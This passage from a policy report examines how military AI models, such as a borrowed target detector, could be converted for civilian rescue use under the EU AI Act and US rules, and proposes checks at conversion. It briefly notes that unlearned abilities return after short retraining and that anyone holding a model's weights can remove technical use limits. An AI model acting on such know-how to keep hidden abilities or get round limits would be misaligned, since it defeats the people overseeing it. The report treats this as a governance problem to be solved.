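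Only the army and its contractor could write the description. Article 25 requires a system's original provider to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the article also imposes duties on companies that supply tools and components. Since the 2026 amendment, a company that breaches any of these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

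But the contractor has a good defense. It supplied the system for a purpose the Act excludes, so it can argue that it never had duties under the Act. Article 25 also frees an original provider from handing over documents if it clearly stated that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The EU treaties also let a government withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

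The rescue service therefore has the duty, but no rule clearly forces the army to share the knowledge needed to fulfil it. The most workable solution is probably for the army to write the documents and let a regulator with a security clearance check them. When police and migration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the Act already requires them to keep the technical documents on their premises, and only regulators with clearance may read them. Extending this arrangement to borrowed military systems would take a fairly small change in the law.

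### The dispute over the exclusion

Besliu interviewed three people who disagree about whether checks at conversion are enough. Ajanovic thinks they come too late and wants prohibitions and human rights oversight while systems are still in military hands. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military AI is already subject to procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory." Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX is skeptical of this because military AI systems keep changing and would need continued monitoring to meet civilian requirements.

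Ajanovic's complaint about timing applies to civilian AI as well. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart," and the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product is released. No regulator watches a civilian company train its model either. But a company planning to sell a high-risk system in Europe knows it will have to describe its data, so it has a reason to keep records. A military developer may never write down anything that a civilian is allowed to read. Requiring military developers to keep a record of their data that civilians can read could solve much of the problem without an inspector present during training.

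Gambula's argument is hard to test because many military rules are secret. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense out of its count because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Constantino and van der Linden offer some support for Gambula from the Netherlands, where the law requires the intelligence service to look after the quality of its data and use trustworthy models. But that law covers only intelligence in one country. Even a strict military certificate, like the demanding tests Grumman's buses passed, has limits, because it covers only military tasks.

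The Act partly meets Slijper's demand, since it requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems in civilian use. Updates are the harder problem. If the army's contractor retrained the detector every month on new combat video, each version would add undocumented data, so even a careful assessment of the January version would be weak evidence about the June version.

### After EU funding ends

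The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research by companies from several countries, shows how easily people could lose track of where a system came from. Besliu looked at two of its projects. The €18 million FaRADAI project, which includes the German sensor maker HENSOLDT, develops AI that can adapt to military settings where data are scarce. The €13.5 million EU-GUARDIAN project, led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

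Both companies have possible routes into civilian markets. Indra markets its IndraMind system for defense operations and for modernizing civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, though it says neither the computers nor the sensors have gone into civilian use. There is no evidence that results from FaRADAI or EU-GUARDIAN have reached a civilian product.

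If they did, the EU might not find out. Besliu reports that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to funded AI systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson said the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that." Gambula said that member states' sovereignty rules out American-style central oversight, but that national authorities could voluntarily adopt common European standards. HENSOLDT referred questions about FaRADAI to the project's coordinator and the EU.

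The fund requires companies to notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of certain results to countries outside the program. That notice could reveal a sale to a foreign buyer, but not a conversion by a company within the EU. A company that released a high-risk civilian version would usually have to register it in an EU database, but the registration form has no field for military funding or training data. Adding one would take little effort.

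### American rules

The closest American counterpart to Recital 24 is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. The memorandum doesn't apply to AI while it is part of a national security system, such as one used for intelligence work or for commanding troops.

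If the federal disaster agency borrowed the army's detector for a flood in Louisiana, it would probably have to follow the memorandum, but a county sheriff or a mining company with the same detector would not. Agencies check their own compliance, and a senior official at each one can waive the requirements.

Contracts determine who may reuse the software. Under the Pentagon's standard terms, the government usually gets unlimited rights to noncommercial software if it paid for all of the development. If the company paid part of the cost, the government usually gets rights for its own purposes only, and these become unlimited after five years. In both cases the company normally keeps ownership and can sell a civilian version if export and secrecy rules allow it.

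These terms were written with programs, manuals and databases in mind, so it isn't settled how they apply to model weights trained on government data. The terms could stop a company from reusing military video without permission, but they can't stop it from selling a model it fully owns that works badly.

A model trained on classified information must also be officially declassified. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who puts classified information into a new document to carry over the classification. Nobody can reliably find and remove one secret from a model's billions of weights the way a reviewer can black out a paragraph in a report. Officials will therefore be tempted to keep the whole model classified, since a leak would hurt them more than a better insulator detector would help them. A declassification review could keep secrets from reaching civilians, but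 the reviewer would have no reason to check for risks to civilians, such as children on roofs.

### What disabling a model could mean

The Pentagon uses codes to specify how staff should disable equipment before disposing of it, a process called demilitarization. The codes were designed for physical equipment, so the right-hand column here is an inference.

| Code | Instruction for equipment | Possible equivalent for a model |
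|---|---|---|
| A | No disabling needed | Release the weights unchanged |
| C | Remove or disable the key military parts | Delete a separate targeting program or group of weights |
| D | Destroy the item so that nobody can restore it | Delete every copy |
| F | Follow special instructions from the item's manager | Follow a removal and testing plan written for that model |
| P | Declassify and disable a classified item before release | Keep the model on classified networks unless reviewers can clear it |

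Code C works for a truck because a mechanic can remove the gun mount and leave the engine. Some AI systems also have military parts that can be removed. A drone might carry a detector, a file of enemy radar signals and a program that ranks targets, and the company could delete the file and the ranking program and sell the detector. Within a single neural network, military and civilian abilities usually share weights, unless the developers kept them separate during training.

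Code D is stricter and requires that nobody be able to make the item usable again. Unlearning doesn't meet this standard, because brief retraining restored abilities in laboratory experiments. Deleting the model meets it only if no copy survives. When staff destroy a weapon, one person certifies the work and another verifies it. Two people could confirm that a file was deleted, but they couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

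The Pentagon lends rifles and armored vehicles to police without disabling them, and keeps ownership so that it can demand them back. A loan like this gives the lender much less control over a model, because the borrower could copy it. An army could keep more control by running the model on its own servers and sending the rescue service only the results.

### Possible checks at conversion

Five checks could each catch a different failure. Most adapt proposals that people made for other purposes.

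A record of origin would inform a buyer of a model's military past. It would list the base model, the military datasets, any later training and the alarm thresholds. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" that explain why and how people collected a dataset, and the AI Act requires similar information for high-risk systems. Requiring a record of origin for every model with military training is an inference from these two sources. The record could be useful without revealing secrets. If it said "infrared video of vehicles, desert, labeled by military analysts", a buyer would know to test the model in rain and around pedestrians. Developers would have to write the record during the military work, before staff leave and files disappear. A dishonest seller could still leave things out.

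Capability tests would check whether the model retains abilities that should have been removed and whether it misses ordinary hazards. Che, Casper and colleagues recommended tampering with models to expose hidden abilities, but making such tests a condition of conversion is this report's inference. The rescue service could write the hazard test using its own footage of people on roofs and in water. If the military abilities are classified, only the ministry could write the test for them. Slijper's argument implies that testers should repeat both tests after every major update.

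Restarting from a civilian base model would prevent retained knowledge more reliably than any test could detect it, provided the company also kept the military model's outputs out of the new training data. Khlaaf and colleagues want this separation mainly to protect the military side, so extending their argument to protecting civilians is an inference. A restart wouldn't stop engineers from choosing the wrong tests. It would be hardest on small companies with no civilian model, so a regulator might require it only for models trained on classified data.

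Limits on use are meant to guard against a later change of purpose, such as police using a flood-rescue system on a protest. Longo proposes building such limits into a system from the start. A promise in a contract is weak protection if nobody checks that it is kept. A technical limit is stronger, such as one that lets the borrowed detector work only over the flooded area and only for seven days. For a technical limit to hold, the army must keep control of the server, because a user who has the weights and the software can remove the restriction.

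Review by an outside body would catch a seller or agency that judges its own system too leniently. Constantino and van der Linden call for common European rules and continuous oversight of AI in intelligence and security work, and Ajanovic also wants oversight at the military stage. Neither goes as far as proposing an inspectorate for converted models. Its staff would need security clearances, technical skill and independence from the ministry that supplied the system. They would also need time, which a rescue service doesn't have once a river is rising, so an army that expects to lend out its detector could submit it for review in advance.
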